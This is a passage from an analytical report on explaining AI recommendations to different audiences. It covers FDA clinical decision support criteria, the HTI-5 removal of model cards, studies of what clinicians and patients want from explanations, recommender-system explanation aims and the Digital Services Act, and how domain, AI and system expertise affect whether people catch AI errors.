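The first five items describe the product, so they can go in its labeling. The last has to appear in the output because it differs for each patient. The FDA adds that professionals will find it easier to understand a recommendation if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. It also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant facts first, with more detail available on request.

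A prompt that followed this advice might read as follows, with invented details:

> The estimated MRSA risk is 6%, and an expert panel recommends ceftriaxone when the risk is below 10%. The main reasons for the estimate are that the patient has no resistant infection on record and this hospital has had few resistant cultures. Records from other hospital companies were not checked.

Before anyone uses the software, the developer has to work out which records can't reach it and write the notice in the last line. The software can't do this itself, because it can detect an empty field but not an infection that another hospital treated and never reported.

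Two of the guidance's hypothetical products fail Criterion 4 despite fairly informative labels. One suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and clearly identified its users and patients. But doctors can't tell which parts of the record it considered, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. People who think validation is enough would want to know whether the data were independent, but might tolerate the other two gaps. The FDA lists all three as reasons for failure, and leaving out the most influential variables amounts to not explaining the individual recommendation.

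The other product ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It shows the facts it takes from the patient's record, but it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. It also leaves out the drugs' warnings and contraindications. A caption such as "based on this patient's age and diagnosis" would be accurate, but the doctor still couldn't judge the ranking from it.

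A third example passes. It uses age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The doctor sees the patient's steps over time next to those of similar people, with a note about missing days and highly variable measurements. A doctor who knows that the patient spent two weeks in bed with a broken ankle can disregard the resulting drop in steps.

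Criterion 4 has a weakness as a test of explanations, because it depends on what the developer intends doctors to be able to do. A doctor could accept every prompt without reading any of the six items provided. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it doesn't set a pass rate. A hospital that wants evidence that doctors actually review the items has to write its own pass criterion.

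### How one changed fact can make the prompt a device

The FDA concludes that the software in its antibiotic example would become a device under its oversight if the prompt also analyzed spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose a bacterial infection. The software would then fail Criterion 1 because it analyzes a signal, and no explanation of its recommendations could change that.

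The same finding can be acceptable if a legally marketed laboratory device analyzes the sample and puts the result in the record. The result is then generally medical information that the prompt can use. This makes some sense, since a doctor can weigh "culture positive for MRSA" against the patient's condition but probably can't check a spectrum. However, the criterion also covers heart tracings, which cardiologists read every day, so it doesn't match what the recipient can understand.

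The prompt would become a device if the developer intended it for patients in septic shock, even with the original inputs, the same doctor and the same words on the screen. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

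The guidance makes a similar distinction for software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The software can qualify for enforcement discretion if it predicts future risk, but not if it predicts events in the next 24 hours. A shorter explanation probably wouldn't make the 24-hour version eligible, because the agency objects to the lack of time for review. For the same reason, EASA holds that real-time explanations don't help with time-critical decisions.

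But the FDA doesn't define urgency in minutes, and a pneumonia admission falls between an emergency and a routine appointment. The developer could restrict the prompt to patients who aren't critically ill and state that limit in the intended use. This would help with the legal classification, but the guidance's examples refer to the time a professional is *expected* to have. A doctor with ten admissions waiting may still have no time to review the prompt.

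Finally, if the software shows the original, non-urgent prompt to the patient, it is a device, as is all software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers. An explanation that helps the software qualify as a non-device when a doctor reads it doesn't help when a patient does. A reason for the distinction is that patients usually can't examine themselves, order another test or compare their case with hundreds of others. But the FDA defines a health professional by license, not by knowledge of the subject, so the term includes a technologist who knows little about antibiotic resistance and excludes a patient who is a retired microbiologist.

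In each of these cases, the developer can still sell the software but must meet any device requirements that apply. These can include clearance or approval before sale, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements for some functions. Software that analyzes scans can't meet Criterion 1, yet radiology has more FDA-approved AI devices than any other area (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*). Device regulation moves some of the checking from the doctor to the regulator, which is reasonable when decisions are urgent, because a regulator can examine test results for months while a doctor has minutes. An explanation may still help the doctor, but it no longer decides the software's legal status.

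### The disappearing label for predictive tools

Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of certified electronic health record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. The attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, among other subjects, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

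As of early December 2026, the requirement is still formally in force, but it has only weeks left. The federal health-IT office (ONC) finalized a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 on 26 October. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule eliminates the "model cards", as the source attributes are commonly called. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December, though a few provisions start on 1 January 2027. The requirement is more likely to end on the earlier date, because ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* scheduled the change to decision support for when the rule takes effect.

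ONC originally proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Developers therefore keep many obligations that ONC had planned to drop, but not this one.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* lists a lack of demonstrated clinical utility among ONC's reasons for the proposal. The California Attorney General (2026) disagreed in a letter to the agency, comparing the model card to a nutrition label. Both could be partly right. The model card may be most useful before purchase, so little use at the bedside is weak evidence against it. A doctor treating a patient may never open a page about training data, but the hospital committee that chooses the software could use that page to reject a tool tested only on patients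 very different from the hospital's own.

The source attributes describe a tool in general, so losing them won't change what a doctor learns about one patient's 6%. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a health-IT association's summary of the original rule, developers could provide them even through a link out of the record system. The attributes overlap considerably with the first five items on the FDA's list, so developers who want to meet Criterion 4 will still have a reason to supply similar information, but a hospital that depends on it should now require it in the contract.

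### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians say they want explanations, but other factors matter more to their trust in a system. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They preferred a box around the relevant part of the image combined with a written report. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, but the professionals consistently asked for explanations.

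These answers are compatible because a doctor can trust the antibiotic prompt's trial results and still not know from them whether the prompt took last year's infection into account.

Clinicians and AI experts differ over what information an explanation should contain. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews held in the Netherlands in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance metrics. A developer who writes for other developers may therefore describe the model well but leave the doctor unsure whether to change a medical order.

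The clinicians also developed practical expertise by experimenting with the systems, much like the latent explainability that EASA describes in pilots. They largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported limited legal, organizational and structural support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. Better-worded explanations can't provide that support. If an explanation makes a doctor suspect that the prompt is missing data, the doctor needs to be able to report it to someone who will act on it for the next patient. The interviews covered a small group in one country, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how common it is.

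Bergomi and colleagues compared specific types of explanation. They showed ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, real cases of COVID-19 patients, with predictions of whether each patient needed hospital or home care. Half the clinicians specialized in infectious diseases and half in emergency medicine. Each saw ten cases and rated three explanations per case for how understandable they were and how much they helped with the decision:

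- SHAP, a method that gives each input a number for how far it moved the prediction toward hospital or home;
- AraucanaXAI, which builds a small decision tree around the patient's case and turns it into if-then rules;
- a Bayesian network, a readable model that links the inputs through probabilities and makes its own prediction.

The clinicians preferred SHAP for its simplicity. Overall, explanations that they found easier to understand also seemed more useful for making decisions. But the correlation was only 0.17 for AraucanaXAI among the emergency doctors, so a rule that is easy to follow doesn't necessarily help someone decide what to do.

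The researchers also paired clinicians from the two specialties by experience and gave both members of each pair the same cases. No pair reached even moderate agreement in its ratings of any method. One senior doctor's approval would therefore be a poor basis for choosing an explanation design for a whole hospital.

The ratings also don't show that the explanations helped clinicians notice mistakes. Five of each clinician's ten predictions conflicted with what had actually happened to the patient, yet clinicians complied with the predictions 86% of the time on average. If this figure covers all ten cases, they accepted about 8.6 of them. No more than five of those could have been correct, so they accepted at least 3.6 of the five incorrect ones:

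(8.6 − 5) / 5 = 72%

Some of this agreement may have been reasonable, because "incorrect" here means different from what doctors did during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The researchers also showed the correct predictions first, which may have built trust before the incorrect ones appeared. Still, Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, and half the participants in Wagner and Schlippe's survey trusted false diagnoses too.

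Clinicians may not open an explanation they have asked for. One clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, would click on it only if the predicted risk conflicted with their own impression of the patient. This saves time, and it is sensible to look for reasons when there is a disagreement. But the doctor and the software can both be wrong. If the doctor doesn't know about the infection treated elsewhere and the software has no record of it, they will agree on ceftriaxone and the doctor won't open the explanation. The notice about missing records should therefore appear on the prompt itself, while the detailed reasons can stay behind a click.

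The need for explanation also depends on the decision. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse contrasted assigning a patient to a bed with diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease. The diagnosis needs more explanation because it has several plausible answers. Some participants also thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff.

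A senior doctor in the same study preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Explanations in familiar medical terms are quicker to check, but this doctor's reason concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model. A developer who selects the method that doctors find most natural may therefore hide an odd pattern that doctors need to see.

Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* that explanations are critical in low- and middle-income countries, where doctors often can't confirm an AI output with another test or a specialist's opinion. A clear explanation can point a doctor to a symptom worth checking again, but it can't replace the missing test, so hospitals there also need strong evidence that the model works for patients like theirs.

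### What patients ask for

The patient receiving ceftriaxone has a different use for an explanation, because the patient doesn't choose the drug but may be able to correct the record. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report on Bioengineer.org, describes a study that gave clinical scenarios to physicians and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what causes a condition and how. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

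For the antibiotic, a counterfactual might read, "If you had recently had a resistant infection, we would have considered a broader antibiotic." A patient who had one last year at another hospital now has a reason to mention it, which can fill a gap in the records, and doesn't need to understand a risk model to do so. Satisfaction doesn't show that real patients would respond this way, but a hospital could test it by counting how often patients supply relevant corrections after reading each type of explanation.

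Patients also care about the AI's part in the decision. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes experiments with written scenarios in which a physician used AI while making a decision. Participants trusted the decision less if the AI had already suggested a diagnosis than if it had supplied only extra analyses or visualizations. Some worried that a wrong suggestion could bias the physician. The antibiotic prompt partly avoids this problem because it appears after the doctor has chosen a drug. The hospital could truthfully tell the patient this, but the experiments don't show whether doing so would restore trust.

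Patients will often get their explanation from the doctor. Susanto and colleagues cite studies of a tool for assessing the risk of a blood clot in the lung, in which explanations that highlighted individual risk factors helped clinicians explain results to patients. Relying on the doctor works only if he or she has read the recommendation. The doctor can then leave out irrelevant details, check that the patient has understood, and add reasons that were not part of the software's analysis.

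### When no doctor reads the prescription first

As Utah's 2026 prescribing pilots progress, an AI's choice of drug can take effect without a doctor reading it first. Under the European Commission's definitions, the output is then a decision rather than a recommendation. It also doesn't fit the FDA's idea of independent review, because no professional reviews the basis for the choice before the patient gets the drug.

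Only the patient is certain to be present before the first dose, so the patient should receive the facts behind the choice of drug in a form that is easy to correct. These include the symptoms, allergies and other medicines the system relied on, and any answer that would have changed the recommendation. The patient also needs to know what side effects to watch for and how to reach a doctor. A patient can then notice a missing allergy, but usually can't judge whether another drug would have been better.

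That judgement has to be left to people who see many prescriptions, such as the regulators who authorize a system and any doctors who audit it. They need the investigator's kind of explanation for each choice. Even a careful audit can't replace reading each prescription in advance. If one prescription in 200 is harmful, an auditor who reads 200 at random has a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones (0.995²⁰⁰). The audit also comes too late for a patient who has already taken the drug.

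*Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a Gallup poll that found patients more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assume. Human oversight made such decisions acceptable to them. A patient who gets a prescription from an AI may reasonably assume that a doctor has approved it, so the explanation should first state whether one has.

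## What users of shopping, film and news recommendations need

A subscriber who dislikes a recommended film can turn it off, so the service has no safety reason to explain the recommendation. Shops and streaming services still explain many recommendations, because explanations can serve other purposes, some of which benefit the service more than the user.

### Seven aims that can conflict

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims for an explanation in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*. The last column shows how a streaming service could measure each one.

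| Aim | Purpose | Possible measure for the Danish film |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Subscribers can correctly say what put the film first |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | Subscribers can correct a mistaken assumption, and their recommendations change |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | Subscribers say they would rely on the next recommendation |
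| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Subscribers like the film about as much as they expected to |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | More subscribers press play |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Subscribers spend less time choosing |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Subscribers give the service a higher rating |

Developers should choose an explanation's main aims before designing it, because improving one can harm another. For example, "it is a funny comedy" can be effective in helping someone choose a film, but it is not transparent if the system recommended the film because similar users liked it. "The distributor paid us to promote this film" would be transparent, but it would probably reduce both trust and the number of people who watch the film.

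Tintarev and Masthoff found a less obvious conflict in four experiments with films and cameras. Personalizing short item descriptions to the features that mattered to each participant made them less effective at helping people judge the items, although it may have increased satisfaction. The researchers had expected personalization to make the descriptions more effective. One possible reason for the result is that a shopper who cares about zoom and reads mostly about it learns less about the rest of the camera.

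### Selling an item or helping someone judge it

Early research mostly measured persuasion. In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation by asking people how likely they would be to see the film. Simple explanations, such as a chart of similar users' ratings or a figure for the system's past accuracy, did better than abstract ones. Mentioning a favorite actor was also persuasive, but people's responses to it varied widely.

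Bilgic and Mooney argued in 2005 that this was the wrong measure, because an explanation can sell people a book they won't enjoy. Their participants rated a book after reading only the explanation, then rated it again after learning more about it. The measure was

gap = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item

If a subscriber reads the explanation and expects to give a film 5 stars, but gives it 3 after watching, the gap is +2, so the explanation made the film sound better than the subscriber found it. Averaging the gaps isn't enough to judge an explanation, because one viewer's +2 and another's −2 average to zero, the same result as if both had predicted their ratings exactly.

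Bilgic and Mooney found that a chart of similar users' ratings made readers overestimate books. The earlier study had found this type of explanation persuasive. Explanations based on a book's content, or on the reader's own past ratings, gave a more accurate impression. A shop that tests explanations by counting purchases would therefore tend to select those that oversell. It should also count returns, and a streaming service should count films that people abandon.

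Explanations may help users more if they include an item's drawbacks. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among the AI answers a user judges correct. Explanations that argued only for the answer produced a very high rate of false trust, while those that gave both merits and demerits produced the lowest. Those answers were objectively right or wrong, whereas film recommendations depend on taste, but a subscriber could still use a caption that mentions a film's slow first hour.

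### Whether users want an explanation

Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, interviewed 21 people about everyday intelligent software and asked another 14 to keep a diary for two weeks. The diary keepers wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries, and the interviewees tended to think reading one would take more effort than it was worth.

People ask for quite a lot of information about recommendations when a researcher raises the subject. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023), in *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, showed shopping, housing and film recommendations to five focus groups with 30 participants in total. The participants wanted non-technical explanations tailored to them, with more information on demand. They also wanted to know how the service used their personal data and to see detailed feedback from other users.

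The diary is better evidence of how often people want an explanation in daily use, because the focus group participants had set aside about 90 minutes to discuss the subject. The focus groups are more useful for deciding what to provide when someone wants one. A "why this?" link next to the Danish film would suit both findings. But the 7% figure can't show how often an explanation would have helped, since people don't ask about a problem they haven't noticed.

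### Reasons with no content

An experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests that people may accept a reason without considering what it says. A researcher asked people at a library copier to let her copy five pages first. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. This rose to 94% when she said she was in a rush, and to 93% when she said only that she had to make copies. Langer and colleagues proposed that people think carefully about a reason only when something prompts them to, and choosing a film rarely prompts them to.

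Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a meal-planning app. Thirty people used it to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw informative ones, and a third saw "placebic" ones such as "we need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", which sound like reasons but add no information.

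The groups that saw placebic and informative explanations reported similar levels of trust, generally higher than the group that saw none. Four of the ten people in each explanation group chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did, but with such small groups this could be chance. The placebic explanations were not quite empty, because they told people that following the recommendation would give the best result, which is a claim about quality. The "informative" explanations described calculations that never took place, because the researchers had only simulated the app.

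In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger experiment that also measured what people learned. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming American retirement benefits in a series of invented cases. During practice, some participants received useful reasons, such as "this person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Others read that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits", which restated the answer. A control group received no explanations.

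In a later test without explanations, the group that had received useful reasons missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the control group. The two groups that had received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference between them. The useful-reasons group's advantage over the control group was statistically significant for the bonus payments participants earned for accuracy, but not for the error in years.

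Empty explanations don't always increase trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that adding an explanation never increased the trust people reported, and that they distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation it came with. Those users could see the classifier's mistakes. A subscriber can also recognise a bad film recommendation after ten minutes of watching, but someone following a diet plan may not find out for months that it doesn't work.

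### Captions written by language models

Language models make it cheap to write a fluent, personal caption for every item. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, tested such captions on 326 students and staff at a Belgian university. Their recommender describes each person as a mixture of five types of viewer and predicts a rating of

h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₅w₅

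Each w is the rating one type would give the film, and each h is that type's share of the subscriber, so the shares add up to 1. If the subscriber is 70% a type that would rate the Danish film 5 and 30% a type that would rate it 3, the prediction is 4.4.

A language model wrote some captions from this calculation and others from a list of films the person had liked. Participants rated the captions based on liked films as slightly more transparent, even though the recommender doesn't compare a new film with old favorites. Participants who saw explanations did not differ significantly in their opinions of the recommended films from a group that saw none.

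The comparison wasn't quite fair to the faithful captions, because the researchers had told the language model not to mention the mixture of types. One caption, for example, said that *Forrest Gump* "blends an epic and emotional story", which explains almost nothing about the calculation. The researchers also asked for captions that would spark curiosity, which is a persuasive aim and an odd one for a developer whose goal is transparency.

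Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, went further and withheld the facts from the language model. In one version, they told it only the film's title, that the reader was an ordinary viewer and that the explanation should make the system more transparent. It made up a viewing history or a favorite genre. The 216 participants rated these captions highest on average, at 3.63 out of 5. Captions based on the recommender's actual path from a watched film to the recommended one scored lowest, at 3.12.

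Length may account for part of this result. The captions based on the real path were the shortest, at about one sentence, and participants generally preferred longer ones. Participants were also judging recommendations for people in a film dataset, so they couldn't spot an invented viewing history as easily as a subscriber could spot a false statement about their own. But across all the captions, participants agreed most strongly with the statement that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations, even though some of the explanations were made up.

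Using another language model as a reviewer doesn't solve the problem. Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 models rate the captions and concluded that neither people nor models reliably detect false content. A streaming service can do better with a simple database check that the subscriber has watched every film a caption mentions. This would catch an invented viewing history, but showing that those films affected the recommendation requires the faithfulness tests described later.

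If a service does explain a low-stakes recommendation, the explanation should be true. A false explanation can make a paid promotion look like personal advice, and the user probably won't notice.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024, requires online platforms to give a general explanation of their recommender systems, not a reason for each item. Their terms and conditions must set out the systems' main parameters in plain language, including at least the most significant criteria for what users see and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to choose between them from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear.

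A marketplace could meet the disclosure duty by stating that it ranks products mainly by past purchases, price and delivery time, and explaining why purchases count most. A shopper would still not know why a particular camera came first. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) reports that policymakers want platforms to explain specific recommendations to users, but Article 27 doesn't require such explanations.

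The article also applies only to platforms that distribute content on behalf of their users, such as social networks and marketplaces, and it exempts most small companies. A streaming service that licenses its own catalog probably falls outside it, so the service may not have to explain the Danish film recommendation even in general terms.

Regulators and courts have so far paid more attention to user controls and design than to the reasons for individual recommendations. In June 2025, the European Commission made commitments by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender system. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court of first instance ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple, lasting way to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. The Commission's first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, €120 million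 against X in December 2025, wasn't about recommendations. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing its highly personalized recommender and features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

An explanation is of limited use to someone who can't act on it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) notes that TikTok users have reported that the "Not Interested" button fails to stop potentially damaging videos. An accurate caption explaining why each video was recommended wouldn't help them much. They need scrutability, which is the ability to correct the system when it is wrong. The platform can test for it by measuring whether similar videos appear less often after someone presses the button.

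### When a recommender stops being low-stakes

A formula that ranks films can also rank job advertisements, diet plans or political news, and some of these uses aren't low-stakes.

A stricter requirement is most justified when users can't easily discover a mistake. People can find out whether a film suits them by watching it, but they have no way to judge a job advertisement they never see. Suppose a site shows a warehouse manager's vacancy to 300 of 1,000 qualified men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women. All 500 people who see it could get the caption "because you have managed a warehouse", and it could be true for each of them, but they couldn't tell from it that the site showed the vacancy to more men than women. The other 1,500 people would get no caption. The site therefore has to compare the groups itself and give auditors the data to check. EU law also treats this use differently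 from film recommendations, since Annex III of the AI Act lists AI systems intended for placing targeted job advertisements.

Users often lack the knowledge to check health advice. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites evidence that plausible advice can lead people to trust incorrect information, especially when they know little about the subject. If the meal-planning app recommends a high-protein diet, someone with kidney disease needs to know that the app did not ask about it. The developer should state such omissions next to the recommendation, as in the antibiotic prompt, and should have evidence that the advice is safe for the people who receive it.

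The harm can also fall on people who never used the recommender. A reader may enjoy a false story about an election and have no complaint about the recommendation, so readers' preferences are a poor safeguard. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI-generated answers, and many preferred the objectively worse answer if it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. A news service should therefore check sources and accuracy before ranking stories, rather than rely on explanations to help readers reject false ones.

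Scale matters even when each recommendation carries very little risk. If a platform makes 100 million recommendations a day and one in 10 million leads to serious harm, it seriously harms ten people a day. Diversion software with the same rate of harm, used ten times a day, would cause serious harm about once every 2,700 years. The ICO's impact factor concerns one person, so a developer also needs to multiply that impact by the number of people affected. The Digital Services Act accounts for scale by requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including risks to elections, public health and children.

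A recommender needs closer scrutiny if the service profits from users' bad choices or gives them little chance to refuse. If a shop earns more from one camera than another, users should be able to see that commercial interest. If a feed plays the next video automatically, they should be able to turn autoplay off.

A feed can use the same formula to rank a cake recipe, a fasting plan and a claim about polling stations. The platform could leave the recipe unexplained, but it should check the fasting plan for safety and the polling claim for accuracy before recommending either. To do this, it must identify each item's type and test how often it mistakes a fasting plan for a recipe.

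## Matching the explanation to the recipient's expertise

A dietitian who sees a fasting plan in a feed will probably notice that it doesn't mention diabetes. Most other readers won't, however clearly the platform explains why it recommended the plan. An explanation that is enough for one person can therefore be useless to another. "Expert" is too vague a word for a requirement, because someone can know a lot about medicine and almost nothing about AI, or the reverse.

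### Three kinds of expertise

Domain expertise is skill in the work the recommendation concerns, such as reading X-rays. AI expertise is knowledge of how machine-learning systems work and fail. System familiarity is knowledge of one particular system, which people gain from training on it and using it. With the antibiotic prompt, each helps a doctor check something different:

| Kind of expertise | What it helps the doctor check | What the doctor may still miss |
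|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Whether ceftriaxone suits this patient | Whether the 6% estimate is reliable for unusual patients |
| AI expertise | Whether the developer tested the model on similar patients | Whether a 6% risk is acceptable for someone this ill |
| System familiarity | Whether the prompt could have seen another hospital's records | Whether the latest update changed that |

Domain expertise helps people reject bad advice, but only somewhat. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine the same eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, written by human experts but attributed to an AI for some participants. Each doctor received two wrong suggestions. Among the radiologists, 28% reached the right diagnosis in both of these cases, and 28% were wrong in both. For the other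 doctors, the figures were 17% and 42%. If the remaining doctors were wrong once each, radiologists made a mistake in about 50% of these cases and the other doctors in about 62%.

AI expertise can lead people to see more in an explanation than it contains. In one experiment, 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming watched three simulated robots fetch supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its moves, one only stated each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were estimates of how good each available move was, so they couldn't show why one move was better than another.

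Overall, participants ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. But the AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the robot that gave numbers higher, compared with people without AI knowledge. Some of the students said they could use the numbers to debug the robot, although they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some people without AI knowledge were also impressed by the numbers, which they couldn't understand but took as a sign of intelligence. The participants only watched and ranked the robots, so the experiment can't show how either group would make decisions. Still, an engineer who finds a chart of model internals helpful is a poor judge of whether a pilot would find it helpful.

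Low system familiarity can make the other two kinds of expertise irrelevant. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, interviewed scientists who were learning to use AI software for their research. One biologist had hundreds of datasets waiting but had extracted nothing from them because the software was too hard to get working, so explanations of individual outputs would not have helped. Scientists who ran the software with a developer became more confident and independent.

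Simkute also warns of a growing gap between newer professionals, who know about AI but have little domain expertise, and older ones, who have domain expertise but know little about AI. A hospital that shows the same screen to everyone it classes as an expert will probably fail one of these groups.

### How experts and novices check an answer

Experts can often check a short answer because they have many earlier cases to compare it with. For example, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, once moved its queen to the back row in a position where most players would have attacked with a rook. According to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the move was meant to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. A grandmaster who sees the move and a few likely replies can play them through mentally and judge the result. A beginner can follow the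 same moves without seeing why the final position is good, and needs to be told the plan.

In the published version of this research, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could learn from such moves. They searched AlphaZero's internal representations for strategic concepts and kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn. They then showed four grandmasters positions illustrating each concept, along with AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose.

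The researchers didn't have to put the concepts into words because the players could generalize from examples. There were only four grandmasters, and they were studying rather than making decisions under pressure, but the result suggests a useful way to train other experts. An experienced doctor might learn more about the antibiotic model from seeing its risk estimates for ten past patients than from reading a description of its decision trees.

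Novices are more likely to agree with a recommendation because they have fewer cases to compare it with. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), some participants saw anonymized information, so they couldn't use their intuitions about the task and had no grounds for objecting to the AI. They agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 54% for participants who saw ordinary information.

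Intermediate steps can supply some of those grounds. A doctor new to treating pneumonia might read that vancomycin is useful against MRSA, that this patient's MRSA risk is 6%, and that an expert panel considers anything below 10% low enough for ceftriaxone, which doesn't cover MRSA. Each step gives the doctor something to look up or ask a colleague about. But if the last step included the false claim that ceftriaxone covers MRSA, a specialist would notice the error, while the new doctor might find the explanation clear.

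An experiment on insulin dosing found a similar weakness. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, recruited four junior clinicians with one to three years of experience and four senior ones with about four to six. The clinicians chose doses for 40 patient records, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. The researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists:

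| Help available | Average error (units of insulin) | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Accuracy improved significantly among the junior clinicians but hardly changed among the senior ones. Both groups became more confident, so the senior clinicians' extra confidence did not reflect much improvement in their doses. Across all eight clinicians, explanations had no statistically significant advantage over the AI dose alone.

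In ten further cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations, without the clinicians' knowledge, so that they attached the wrong effects to the patient's data. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes turned into harm, particularly for the junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show exactly how much worse the doses became. Each group also had only four clinicians, and many hospitals wouldn't call someone with five years of experience senior. Even so, a developer who adds steps for novices should check those steps more carefully than anything written for specialists, because novices are less likely to catch an error.

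Heat maps color the parts of an image that influenced a model. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, staff at a screening program in Manila said heat maps helped them find abnormalities on chest X-rays, whether they had specialized or only basic skills in reading X-rays. A heat map can show a novice where to look, but the novice still needs to know what tuberculosis looks like to decide whether the shadow there is tuberculosis.

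Experts' stored patterns can mislead them too. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, participants who held the intuitions the researchers expected agreed with the AI 91% of the time when its explanation matched their view of which information mattered, and 25% of the time when it didn't. But a model can use sensible factors and still be wrong, or it can be right for a reason that surprises a specialist, as AlphaZero often was.

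### When guidance gets in an expert's way

Guidance that helps novices can hinder experts, a finding educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Beginners usually learn algebra faster from worked examples than from solving problems unaided. This advantage shrinks as they improve, and eventually the examples can slow their learning. The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few things at once. The written steps organize the problem for a beginner, but someone who already has a method must reconcile the steps with it.

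An experienced pilot could have this problem with the diversion software. If the screen explains why a wet runway lengthens the stopping distance, the pilot has to read past something obvious to reach the notice about traffic. But psychologists found the effect in people who were learning a skill. Deciding whether to accept a recommendation is a different task, so the effect may not carry over.

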